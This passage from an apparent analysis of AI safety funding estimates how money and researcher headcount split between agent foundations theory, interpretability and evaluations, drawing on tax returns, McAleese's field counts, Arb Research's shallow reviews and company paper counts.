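The remaining agent foundations organisations are tiny. They include CORAL, led by Vanessa Kosoy; Dovetail, led by Alex Altair; and Orthogonal, which has worked on giving an AI system a formal goal. The 2024 shallow review lists $238,000 for these three lines of work over two years, or about $119,000 a year. MIRI spent 14 times that annual amount in 2015, when the whole field was much smaller.

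Their full budgets could be larger, since donors do not announce every gift. Tax returns are also less helpful for groups this small. A small charity may only have to file the short form, and a group that operates under another charity's legal status appears in that charity's accounts rather than its own.

### METR and Apollo Research

METR's accounts are simpler because its main work is evaluations, though it also employs policy staff. In 2024 it received $13.6 million, spent $8.2 million and ended the year with $5.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It spent more that year than MIRI did at its peak in 2020.

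METR's surplus for 2024 equals its net assets at the end of the year, which suggests that it started the year with no net assets and that this was its first year of full accounts. The return also shows that related organisations, probably including the Alignment Research Center, where the team had started, paid six of METR's leading staff a total of $458,000. METR's own spending therefore leaves out some of their pay.

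The return also helps check how much more experimenters cost than theorists. The earlier calculation used ratios of total spending to wages of 1.6 for MIRI and 3.3 for Redwood Research, so with equal wages an experimenter cost about 2.1 times as much as a theorist. METR's ratio in 2024 was about 2.0, and using it in place of Redwood's lowers the 2.1 to about 1.3. If half of all researchers were theorists, theory would then receive 44% of the money instead of 33%. MIRI's ratio was 2.6 in 2015 and 1.5 in 2022, so this ratio can change a lot even at a group that does little experimental work.

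Apollo Research is less clearly a single-agenda organisation. It is best known for evaluations, especially tests of whether models deceive people, but it has also worked on interpretability. The shallow review lists $4.9 million of public funding for it over 2023 and 2024. That total may or may not include an $882,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives as an example. The same fund gave $325,000 to the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team. Counting all of Apollo's money as evaluations funding would overstate the total for evaluations and miss some funding for interpretability.

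### Interpretability groups

The three interpretability groups have different legal forms. Timaeus was a small research group that relied on grants, Transluce is a non-profit laboratory, and Goodfire is a company with private investors. Timaeus is now part of Resolution, so its costs are mixed with those of a much larger organisation that also employs theorists.

The staff numbers of single-agenda organisations can give a rough estimate of their yearly spending. The Overview assumes that each employee of Conjecture, the London start-up, costs $300,000 a year including overheads. At the same rate, METR's estimated staff would cost $9.3 million a year, reasonably close to the $8.2 million it spent in 2024.

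| Group | Estimated yearly cost at 2025 staffing |
|---|---|
| Goodfire | $8.7 million |
| Transluce | $4.5 million |
| Timaeus | $2.4 million |

The estimate for Timaeus is much higher than the $143,000 it started with or the $276,000 recommended for it in 2025, so either it had a lot of other income or its people cost less than $300,000 each. The figures for Transluce and Goodfire could be wrong by a similar margin, especially if Goodfire spends heavily on computing.

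### Whether venture capital is safety funding

The argument for counting Goodfire's investment is that the research matters more than the funder's motives. Someone who works out how a network stores a fact does the same work whether a charity or an investor pays the salary. A compiler who counts the safety teams at AI companies would also be inconsistent to leave out investors, since commercial money pays for those teams too. And a funder deciding where to give next would want to know whether private money lets a line of research grow without grants.

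The argument against counting investors' money as safety research funding is that it may also pay for sales staff, lawyers and product development, and some of it may sit in the bank for years. The research may also have purposes other than safety. A customer might use interpretability to find out why a model performs badly at a profitable task, and fixing that could make the model more capable without making it safer. Whether work counts as safety research depends on its purpose, even if the investor's motives don't matter.

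These arguments support counting the cost of the safety research instead of the amount raised. The Overview does this for Conjecture, estimating that 5 to 15 of its 21 employees worked on safety, at a cost of $1.2 million to $5.5 million a year. The company had raised $25 million, and counting all of it as one year's safety funding would overstate that funding by a factor of about 5 to 21.

For Goodfire, the hard part is deciding how many employees do safety research. The estimate above is $8.7 million a year if all of them do, and about $4.4 million if half do. Reading the company's research and customer announcements would help, but two careful compilers could still disagree.

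### The three lines of work compared

The comparison uses five organisations for theory (MIRI, the Alignment Research Center, CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal), two for evaluations (METR and Apollo), and the three groups above for interpretability.

| Line of work | 2018 | 2022 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to $3.7 million | Up to $6.7 million | $1.8 million to $3.6 million (2025) |
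| Evaluations | None of these groups existed | Part of the Alignment Research Center's $1.4 million | $13.9 million (2024–2025) |
| Interpretability | None of these groups existed | None of these groups existed | $15.6 million (2025) |

The theory figures for 2018 and 2022 are maximums because they include all of MIRI's spending, and the 2022 figure also includes the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team. The latest theory figure is a range that excludes MIRI. The upper end is based on a cost of $300,000 a year for every theorist. The lower end uses the same cost for the Alignment Research Center but $70,000 for people in agent foundations, which is what CORAL's 2025 grant would provide for each of its estimated two staff. The evaluations figure combines METR's tax return with an estimate of $5.7 million for Apollo.

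By these estimates, theory now receives between 6% and 11% of the money for the three lines of work. The share changes noticeably with the treatment of Goodfire:

| Treatment of Goodfire | Theory share |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 8% to 15% |
| Count its estimated yearly cost | 6% to 11% |
| Count a hypothetical $25 million funding round in one year | 4% to 7% |

The choice of organisations guarantees that the theory share will look high in the earlier years, because all five of the evaluations and interpretability groups started in 2023 or 2024. The drop in these accounts from 100% in 2018 to about 10% therefore doesn't measure the change across the field. People at companies and universities were already doing interpretability in 2018, but they had no separate accounts to include.

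The change in dollars is a little more informative. Even the upper end of the latest estimate for theory is below the 2022 maximum. But MIRI spent much of 2022 looking for a new strategy, so spending on theory at these organisations may have fallen since then or may already have been low. The growth in spending on evaluations is much clearer, because METR alone spent nearly six times as much in 2024 as the whole Alignment Research Center did in 2022.

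Resolution is not in the table because its budget cannot be assigned to one line of work. Even a small part of its grant could exceed the table's theory figure, so it could change the comparison in 2026.

### Research that these accounts miss

When MIRI's agent foundations team left, its members planned to continue as independent researchers. Their salaries disappeared from MIRI's accounts, but some of their research continued. Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) describes his return to research more than a month after losing his job, before he had found new funding. Organisational accounts would not record that work, and a later grant to him would appear only in the funder's records.

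Spending by university groups is also hard to measure, because a professor's grants and staff costs are included in the accounts of the whole university. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists David Bau's academic interpretability group as larger than Timaeus, but the group has no tax return of its own. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't have one either, and its costs are part of the company's total spending.

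Leaving these groups out probably lowers the figures for interpretability more than those for agent foundations, since few companies employ people to study agent foundations. But many theorists work alone, so the accounts also miss an unknown amount of theory.

A compiler can account for changes of direction by labelling each organisation separately for each year and splitting its budget between categories during a transition. This requires knowing what its staff were doing at the time, and the accounts are published late. The latest returns for MIRI and METR cover 2024, before Moskovitz's gift to MIRI and the founding of Resolution.

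## What counts of researchers show

Organisational accounts leave out professors' students, small teams inside companies and people who work alone. A count of researchers can include them all, and it doesn't depend on when a funder announced a grant. But nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so counts rely mostly on websites and guesswork.

### One label for each organisation

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 300 FTEs worked on technical AI safety research and 100 on non-technical work such as policy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

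For each organisation he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". He also gave each one a founding year and a single category. Everyone at an organisation therefore counts towards the same kind of research, whatever work they do.

The 69 rows of his technical table sum to 629 FTEs. (The total below the table is 645, for 70 organisations, but his text also uses 629.) Three groups with 25 FTEs between them closed or left technical research in 2024: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and a group at New York University. Removing them leaves 604 FTEs in 2025.

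| Category | FTEs in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1.3% |
| Other theory (Alignment Research Center) | 4 | 0.7% |
| Provably safe AI (ARIA) | 1 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 97 | 16% |

Of the eight people in agent foundations, five are at Dovetail, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. Adding the Alignment Research Center and ARIA brings the theory total to 13 people, or 2.2%.

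Giving each organization a single label distorts the larger categories most. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability, and they make up a third of that category. But Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, and only one is called interpretability. If ten of the 40 researchers were on that team, the category would shrink from 122 FTEs to 92, or 15% of the field.

The UK AI Security Institute is similarly hard to classify. Its 50 researchers make up half of the evaluations category, but it also funds proofs about debate and other supervision methods. Arb Research calls this work asymptotic guarantees and estimates it at 5 to 10 FTEs. Counting those FTEs as theory instead of evaluations would raise the theory total to between 18 and 23.

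The technical table leaves out some theorists. McAleese lists the Center on Long-Term Risk as a non-technical organisation with five staff, but the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* puts it in the theory section, with 10 to 50 FTEs. Some rows in the technical table could be classed as either theoretical or empirical. Vincent Conitzer's group (eight FTEs) works on game theory for AI systems, Steven Byrnes (one) works on how the brain produces social instincts, and two groups with five FTEs each are labelled "interdisciplinary".

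The next table adds these people one step at a time, using McAleese's figure of five for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

| Who counts as a theorist | Theorists | Theory share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations organisations only | 8 | 1.3% |
| Also the Alignment Research Center and ARIA | 13 | 2.2% |
| Also the UK AI Security Institute's work on proofs | 18–23 | 3.0%–3.8% |
| Also the Center on Long-Term Risk | 23–28 | 3.8%–4.6% |
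| Also Conitzer's group, Byrnes and the interdisciplinary groups | 42–47 | 6.9%–7.7% |

The share varies almost sixfold but stays below 8%. The main remaining uncertainty is the miscellaneous category, which McAleese describes as mostly empirical. It includes Google DeepMind, FAR.AI and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. If one in 20 of its 190 people were a theorist, that would add nine or ten theorists, more than the total number of people in agent foundations.

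### Working backwards from 2025

McAleese also plots the number of researchers in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fits a growth rate of 21% a year. These yearly figures are a poor basis for calculating how theory's share changed, because he estimated each organisation's size only once and assumed it had been that size since it was founded.

McAleese's count gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company started, but Seb Farquhar's study of the field put DeepMind's safety team at three or four full-time equivalents in 2016. One commenter, who had been around the field in 2015, thought McAleese's figure of about 50 people for that year was too high and guessed there were at most 30. McAleese agreed and cited DeepMind as an example of the problem.

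He suggested a more realistic model, which he had used in 2022. An organisation starts with one person and grows by the same amount each year until it reaches its present size. Applying both assumptions to his 2025 table gives two different histories. (For the groups that closed, the second version assumes that they reached their listed size in 2024.)

| Year | Constant size: all researchers | Agent foundations | Share | Steady growth: all researchers | Agent foundations | Share |
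|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 10 | 18% | 25 | 7 | 26% |
| 2018 | 134 | 12 | 9% | 53 | 9 | 17% |
| 2022 | 386 | 17 | 4% | 158 | 12 | 8% |
| 2025 | 604 | 8 | 1.3% | 604 | 8 | 1.3% |

The steady-growth estimate fits the commenter's memory of 2015 better. For 2022, however, it gives only about half of the 300 people McAleese counted at the time, while the constant-size estimate is too high, at 386. The true number is probably somewhere in between, since many organisations hire quickly at first and then level off.

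Agent foundations may have had between 9% and 17% of technical researchers in 2018. This range assumes that everyone at MIRI worked on agent foundations, although MIRI's main effort from 2017 was a different, engineering-heavy programme. The share falls steeply under any of these assumptions, but the data cannot show exactly how steeply or in which years.

The counts are more useful for asking why agent foundations' share fell. With constant sizes, agent foundations went from 12 people out of 134 to 8 out of 604. MIRI's departure removed ten people, while Dovetail and Orthogonal added six. If the number had stayed at 12, the share in 2025 would still have been 2.0%. By this calculation, growth in other kinds of research accounts for about nine tenths of the fall.

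The fraction of the fall due to growth elsewhere depends on whether the departures or the growth comes first. If the four people leave first, while the field is still small, agent foundations' share drops from 9.0% to 6.2%, and growth elsewhere accounts for only about 63% of the total fall. With steady growth, the order hardly matters, because agent foundations has about nine people in 2018 and eight in 2025. It would have needed about 59 researchers by 2025 to keep the 9% share it has in the constant-size version.

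This fits MIRI's early budgets, when its share of spending nearly halved while its budget doubled. The number of theorists stayed small and roughly stable as the field grew, so they became a much smaller part of it. That can happen without theorists switching to experiments or funders taking money away from them, though some of both may also have happened.

### Who is missing from the count

Several commenters thought McAleese had missed people at the AI companies. One was surprised by how few researchers he listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another said DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, partly by looking at their published agendas. He accepted that his counts might be too low, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

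Nearly all of those extra people would be empirical researchers, so including them would lower the theory share, but only slightly because it is already low. Doubling the count for the four companies in the table (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) from 90 FTEs to 180 would lower the agent foundations share from 1.3% to 1.2%.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all gone up. In 2022 he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the new graph shows more than 100. The commenter suggested that each new count includes people who had been there for years but whom earlier counts missed, in which case the 2025 figure might also be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese answered that he had added organisations and also changed his assumption about how they grow.

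The second reason seems to explain most of that revision. Applying the old assumption to the new table gives only about 34 researchers in 2016, which is consistent with the earlier estimate. The undercount in 2025 could still be large, but the revised figures for earlier years are weak evidence of that.

A third commenter noticed that the table listed Apart Research, which runs research sprints, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese called it a mistake and said he would remove the duplicate. The table now has one row for Apart, with 30 FTEs. The uncertainty about Apart's FTEs alone is therefore several times the total for agent foundations.

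People who work alone are a bigger problem for measuring theory. Only two individuals, Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, have their own rows. There are no rows for John Wentworth and David Lorell, whom Arb Research lists under natural abstractions, or for Abram Demski, who left MIRI in 2024. Because the category is so small, adding ten independent theorists would raise agent foundations' share from 1.3% to 2.9%, while adding ten independent interpretability researchers would raise that category's share by just over one percentage point.

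University researchers on grants are easy to miss for the same reason. ARIA appears with one FTE, although its £59 million programme pays for research at other institutions. The Alignment Project's 60 grants came after McAleese's count. If each grant pays for one FTE and 36% are theoretical, the same share as among the fields in the call, they would add about 22 theorists and raise the combined theory share from 2.2% to 5.3%. These assumptions are crude, but they suggest that a single funding programme could support more theorists than all the organisations now labelled theoretical.

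Lists of people entering training programmes could reveal a change of direction earlier than a count of the whole field, but they cover only new entrants. If the field grows by 21% a year and nobody leaves, each year's entrants make up about 17% of it at the end of that year. If 5% of those entrants and 1.3% of established researchers work on theory, the overall share would still be only 1.9%. A cohort's interests may also reflect which mentors the programme found, since newcomers cannot easily join an agenda that nobody offers to supervise.

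A survey could ask researchers how they divide their time, which would avoid giving a whole organisation one label, but it would need a representative list of people to ask. Recruiting through internet forums where theorists post would tend to overstate their share, while recruiting through machine-learning conferences would probably miss many of them.

### Counting by research agenda

The yearly shallow reviews instead estimate how many people work on each agenda, so someone who runs evaluations at Anthropic can count as an evaluator.

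Arb Research gives most estimates in the 2025 edition as wide ranges, which are summed in the table below. "Core theory" means the agendas in the review's theory section except those about groups of AI systems, which the review lists separately.

| Kind of research | Agendas with an estimate | Sum of lower ends | Sum of upper ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core theory | 8 | 14 | 73 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 384 | 934 |
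| Evaluations | 12 | 361 | At least 690 |

The evaluations total has no upper limit because two of its estimates are "100+". The theory total is also incomplete, because the agent foundations entry lists eight people but no number of FTEs. The total therefore leaves out much of the research people usually mean by theory.

Theory's share of these three lines of work could be anywhere between 1% and 9%. The low figure combines the smallest estimate for theory with the largest estimates for the other two, and the high figure does the reverse. McAleese's labels give 5.5% for the same three lines, if the Alignment Research Center and ARIA count as theory. The two methods agree only because the review's range is so wide.

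The sums also include many people more than once. Thomas Kwa, Joel Becker and Beth Barnes of METR appear under both capability evaluations and tests of how well models act on their own. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind appears under capability evaluations, tests of situational awareness, and tests of whether models scheme against their overseers. The same happens on a smaller scale in theory, where Wentworth and Lorell appear under both natural abstractions and corrigibility.

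The "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" entries almost certainly cover the same staff, since they have the same list of ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs. The list includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who are presumably not full-time interpretability researchers. Removing one entry reduces the interpretability total to between 354 and 874.

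The lower ends of every estimate in the review add up to about 1,640 FTEs, nearly three times McAleese's total. More than 500 of these are people who improve the behaviour of companies' models after initial training, most of whom he probably did not count. Without them the total is still about 1,140. Some of the remaining difference must come from double counting, and some from academics and company staff missing from his table.

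Double counting probably inflates the count for evaluations more than the count for theory, because the review divides evaluations into many narrow agendas that the same teams work on. The sums may therefore understate theory's share somewhat.

### Comparing the yearly reviews

The reviews have appeared every year since 2023, but only a few agendas are similar enough from year to year to compare. McAleese's single set of staff sizes should be even less useful for measuring change.

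| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy's theory of bounded agents | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Formal models of how powerful AI would behave | 3 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 2 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Alignment Research Center's heuristic explanations | No figure | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Timaeus and similar work on learning | 10 | 10+ | 10–50 |
| Causal abstractions | No figure | 1–10 | 10–30 |
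| Sparse coding | Not listed | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Red-teaming | No figure | 10–50 | 100+ |

(Causal abstractions tries to match a network's internal calculations to a simpler algorithm that people can understand, and sparse coding breaks up its internal activity into separate, recognisable concepts.)

The four theoretical agendas at the top have a combined estimate of 6 to 33 FTEs in both 2024 and 2025. Between those years, the lower ends of the estimates for the three interpretability agendas rose from 21 to 70, and the lower end for red-teaming rose from 10 to 100. This looks like the pattern in McAleese's data, where theory stayed roughly constant and other areas grew rapidly.

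The reviews could easily miss growth in theory, because a range of 1 to 10 would stay the same if a team grew from two people to nine. The 2025 edition is also harder to compare with the previous one, because Arb Research searched more thoroughly. It has about 800 links, up from 300 the year before, and Arb Research says the increase came both from looking harder and from growth in the field.

Some changes in the estimates are hard to believe. The reviews put the number of staff who improve companies' models at about 1,000 in 2023, over 1,000 in 2024 and over 500 in 2025. Half of these people are unlikely to have left in a year when the companies were expanding. The 2024 estimate for work on AI control was nine FTEs and covered only Redwood Research. The 2025 estimate is 5 to 50 FTEs for Redwood, the UK AI Security Institute and three companies together, so its lower end is below the previous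 estimate for Redwood alone.

Estimates for individual organisations disagree too. The 2024 review lists 25 FTEs at FAR.AI, while McAleese lists 15 a year later. Alex Altair's project has two FTEs in the review, but his organisation Dovetail has five in McAleese's table. Dovetail may have grown between the two counts, since it ran a fellowship in that time. With only eight people in agent foundations, a difference of three changes the category's total by more than a third.

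Other counts should not be compared between the two editions, because the 2025 edition reorganized the entries behind them. In 2024 the review had one main entry for evaluations and another for red-teaming, with at least 110 FTEs between them. The 2025 edition splits the main evaluations entry into eleven, and the minimum rises to 361. The interpretability minimum rises from 149 to 384 if the 2024 figure includes research on how models learn, but the 2025 edition moved activation engineering (changing a model's internal signals to steer its output) from the control section into interpretability. It also merged several small agent foundations entries, which had their own estimates, into one entry with no estimate.

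A fair comparison would need one person to assign every researcher to a main agenda, using the same list of agendas for each year. Arb Research has published its data, so someone could do this for the people it names, but those names are examples rather than a complete list of staff.

### What the same people cost

Converting a share of researchers into a share of funding requires an estimate of how much computing power adds to the cost of each empirical researcher.

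Take McAleese's 604 researchers and suppose that each costs $200,000 a year in salary, office space and administration. This figure is invented, but only the ratio between the two costs affects the shares. Suppose also that each empirical researcher uses $100,000 of computing power a year and that theorists use none. With 13 theorists, the calculation is:

- theory: 13 × $200,000 = $2.6 million
- everything else: 591 × $300,000 = $177.3 million
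- theory's share of the money: 2.6 / (2.6 + 177.3) = 1.4%

Theorists made up 2.2% of researchers. Because they are so rare, their share of funding is approximately their share of people divided by the ratio of an empirical researcher's average cost to a theorist's. That ratio is 1.5 here, so theorists account for about 1.5% of funding.

The next table repeats the calculation for other computing costs and for the narrowest and widest definitions of a theorist from earlier in the section.

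| Computing per empirical researcher | 8 theorists | 13 theorists | 47 theorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| $100,000 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| $200,000 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| $500,000 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

Over this range, the estimate depends more on who counts as a theorist than on the price of computing, so better data on computing would not fix an estimate that misclassified researchers. Cheap or donated computing is also hard to count, because a researcher's free use of a company's model may not appear in anyone's budget.

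It is tempting to replace the invented costs with real ones from the 2024 review, which gives both staff and announced funding for some agendas. Dividing the funding for 2023 and 2024 by the number of FTEs, and then by two, produces these figures:

| Work | FTEs | Announced funding, 2023–2024 | Funding per FTE per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 9 | $6.4 million | $355,000 |
| EleutherAI interpretability | 6 | $2.6 million | $220,000 |
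| FAR.AI | 25 | $10.3 million | $205,000 |
| Vanessa Kosoy's agenda | 3 | $123,000 | $20,500 |
| Alex Altair's agenda | 2 | $60,000 | $15,000 |

By these figures, an experimenter costs 10 to 24 times as much as someone in agent foundations. Computing power cannot explain a gap that large. As with Timaeus's early budget, the announced funding is too small to have paid full-time salaries. Using a ratio of 10 or more would greatly understate theory's share of the money. The ratios from tax returns, about 1.3 to 2.1, are more believable because the returns cover organisations' full spending.

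Theorists can also be expensive. The 2023 edition listed 15 FTEs and about £3.4 million of yearly income for the Center on Long-Term Risk, or roughly £225,000 per FTE. Income can differ from spending, but this figure is higher than the announced funding per person for FAR.AI or EleutherAI.

The worked example implies that the whole field spends about $180 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone committed $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025, and it does not pay for the 90 FTEs at AI companies or the 50 at the UK AI Security Institute. Some of its commitments cover several years, which explains part of the mismatch. The remaining mismatch suggests that researchers cost more than $300,000 each on average, or that there are more of them than McAleese found.

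## What is known of spending inside AI companies

None of the large AI companies appears to publish what it spends on safety research, let alone how the money divides between theory, interpretability and evaluations. Outsiders therefore estimate the spending from staff numbers, or look at what the companies publish. But even staff numbers are hard to get. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to tell the columnist Parmy Olson how many people they had working on safety, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her column.

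### Multiplying staff by pay

In 2023 McAleese built a cost model of four companies for *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. He estimated what each safety team would cost if it were a non-profit:

cost = people on the safety team × median salary × 2.

McAleese's rule of thumb, based on the tax returns of MIRI and Redwood Research, is that an employee costs twice their salary. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to the salary, and office space, travel and computing power make up the rest of the increase.

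| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

The total was $32 million a year, about 70% of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. (Twice Anthropic's median salary is actually $720,000, and using that figure would add about $3 million.)

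McAleese estimates the total at $19 million to $54 million. Adding up the low and high figures for the four companies gives a much wider range, $12 million to $73 million. His range is narrower, presumably because the model treats the four estimates as independent, so an overestimate for one company tends to cancel an underestimate for another. But if his definition of a safety team was too narrow, all four estimates are too low, and those errors don't cancel.

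The companies have grown a lot since 2023, so a current estimate needs new team sizes and pay figures. McAleese's later dataset, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, lists 90 safety FTEs across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles at Olson's request. It found 373 people working full time on safety at the four companies in her column, including 119 at Anthropic.

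Reliable pay figures for 2026 are harder to find. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median for American professors in economics, philosophy and political science. Those medians range from $80,000 to $124,000 depending on the subject, which suggests a salary between $240,000 and $370,000. The table's two columns use assumed salaries of $300,000 and $500,000, and both keep McAleese's doubling.

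| Staff count | Salary of $300,000 | Salary of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (McAleese, 2025) | $54 million | $90 million |
| 373 (Glass.ai, 2026) | $224 million | $373 million |

For comparison, Coefficient Giving committed $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025. The companies could be spending anywhere from a third of that to more than twice as much, and most of the uncertainty comes from the headcount.

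Glass.ai's estimates include people who work on security or on protecting users' mental health, as well as temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults). Many of them do not do technical AI safety research. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, and Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams. The salary figures also leave out company shares, which can be a large part of pay at these firms.

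The choice of headcount also affects theory's share. In the earlier worked example, 13 theorists received 1.4% of the field's money. Replacing that example's 90 company researchers with 373 people at $1 million each lowers the share to 0.5%, if all 373 do empirical work.

Nearly all safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic probably do empirical research. Of the safety teams Arb Research lists at these companies, only Google DeepMind's Causal Incentives Working Group is clearly theoretical. It uses mathematical models of cause and effect to study agents' incentives. Arb does not give the group's size.

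### Safety staff as a share of all staff

Arb also gives upper limits for safety staff as a share of each company's workforce. The limits are 5%, 3%, 3%, 2% and 1%, and judging by the rest of the table, they apply to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI respectively. For example, the company with the 2% limit has no obligations under the EU's code of practice for AI models, which Meta refused to sign. Glass.ai's count is compatible with these limits, since 373 people out of more than 11,000 is at most 3.4%.

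Two ways of calculating Google DeepMind's safety spending give very different figures, and neither is a good estimate. The first multiplies the company's spending by the share of its staff who work on safety. Arb puts its explicit spending in 2024 at £1.3 billion, and 3% of that is £39 million, or about $52 million. The second multiplies McAleese's figure of 30 FTEs by his 2023 cost of $400,000 each, which gives $12 million. The two results do not contradict each other, because the $52 million is a ceiling. The £1.3 billion leaves out most of the company's real costs, including the computing power for its Gemini models, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that computing power safety researchers use.

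Counts of safety staff can also change when a company reorganises. After the leaders of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned in 2024, the company moved the remaining researchers into its wider research arm, as Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Arb reports that safety at Meta is "integrated into" capabilities research. A count of only the teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their names would fall after such a merger, even if everyone kept doing the same work.

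### Whether routine training counts

The largest group whose work might count as safety research does what Arb calls iterative alignment. This group amounts to 500 or more full-time equivalents, mostly in company teams. They nudge a model towards better behaviour by optimising its outputs. For example, they might collect people's ratings of its answers, train it to give answers like the preferred ones, test the result and repeat.

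Adding 500 people to McAleese's 604 has a large effect on the theory share:

| Who counts as a theorist | Share without the 500 | Share with the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations organisations (8) | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Also the Alignment Research Center and ARIA (13) | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Widest definition (47, which also raises the total from 604 to 609) | 7.7% | 4.2% |

Each share falls by about 45%, however many theorists there are. Shares of money fall further because company staff are expensive. At $600,000 each, the 500 would cost $300 million a year, compared with $180 million for the whole field in the earlier example. The 13 theorists' share of the money would drop from 1.4% to about 0.5%.

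There is a decent case for including these people, since they try to make AI systems behave as intended, and one of their main methods, training on human feedback, began as a safety technique. The arguments against are that companies need this work to sell chatbots at all, and that the work rests on assumptions many safety researchers reject, such as that models will not learn to deceive the people training them. Much of it may not be research either. An engineer who adjusts a chatbot to refuse fewer harmless requests has improved a product, but may not have produced a theory, experiment or measurement that anyone else can use.

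Someone compiling these figures could include only the people who publish on iterative alignment, but Arb's estimate is too vague to divide that way. It is probably better to report the theory share both with and without them.

### What three companies published from 2022 to 2024

A company's papers show what kinds of research it does, or at least is willing to make public. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, studied papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation. They searched the websites by hand and a preprint server with software that looked for safety-related terms in titles.

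They kept papers about developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, which left 80. From the titles and abstracts, they assigned each paper to the single category that fitted best, then used a language model to check their choices. An earlier version of the study wrongly left out some papers because of faulty code. These are the corrected counts:

| Category | Papers | Share |
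|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
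| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% |

Interpretability looks like a general priority of the companies, but Anthropic wrote 12 of the papers. (Delaney and colleagues give the total as 17 in that passage and 19 elsewhere, probably because they missed one number when they corrected the study.)

The "safety by design" category covers agent foundations, guaranteed-safe AI and the emulation of human brains, so the companies published at most two papers on agent foundations in two and a half years. This limit does not apply to theory in general, because the categories sort papers by topic rather than method. The power-seeking category includes both experiments and formal arguments about what trained systems will do, and a proof about debate would go under human feedback.

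The method would also miss some company theorists. If an academic is the first author and a DeepMind researcher the second, the paper is counted only if DeepMind links to it. A paper can also be missed because its title lacks the right words. Delaney and colleagues give the example of "Melting Pot 2.0", a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, and warn that the count of zero for multi-agent safety understates DeepMind's work.

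Some results never become papers. A company may keep research on robustness private because it would help attackers, or keep a useful training method from its competitors. These reasons apply less to agent foundations, since a definition of agency is unlikely to help attackers or competitors. However, MIRI kept much of its own work private.

### Why companies publish little theory

To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues also asked how each kind of research benefits a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

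Training on human feedback makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content and much more helpful. The benefits of interpretability research are less obvious, but it attracts technical recruits, could help a company comply with rules that require AI decisions to be explainable, and might lead to better models.

Companies have little to gain from research on safety by design. Few members of the public follow it, regulators can hardly order a company to make a speculative breakthrough, and it is unlikely to improve products soon. Switching to a fundamentally different kind of AI would also be difficult because deep learning has no well-researched alternative. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected slow progress in this category without outside support. They expected the same for multi-agent safety and model organisms, though they thought Anthropic might continue its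 work on model organisms anyway.

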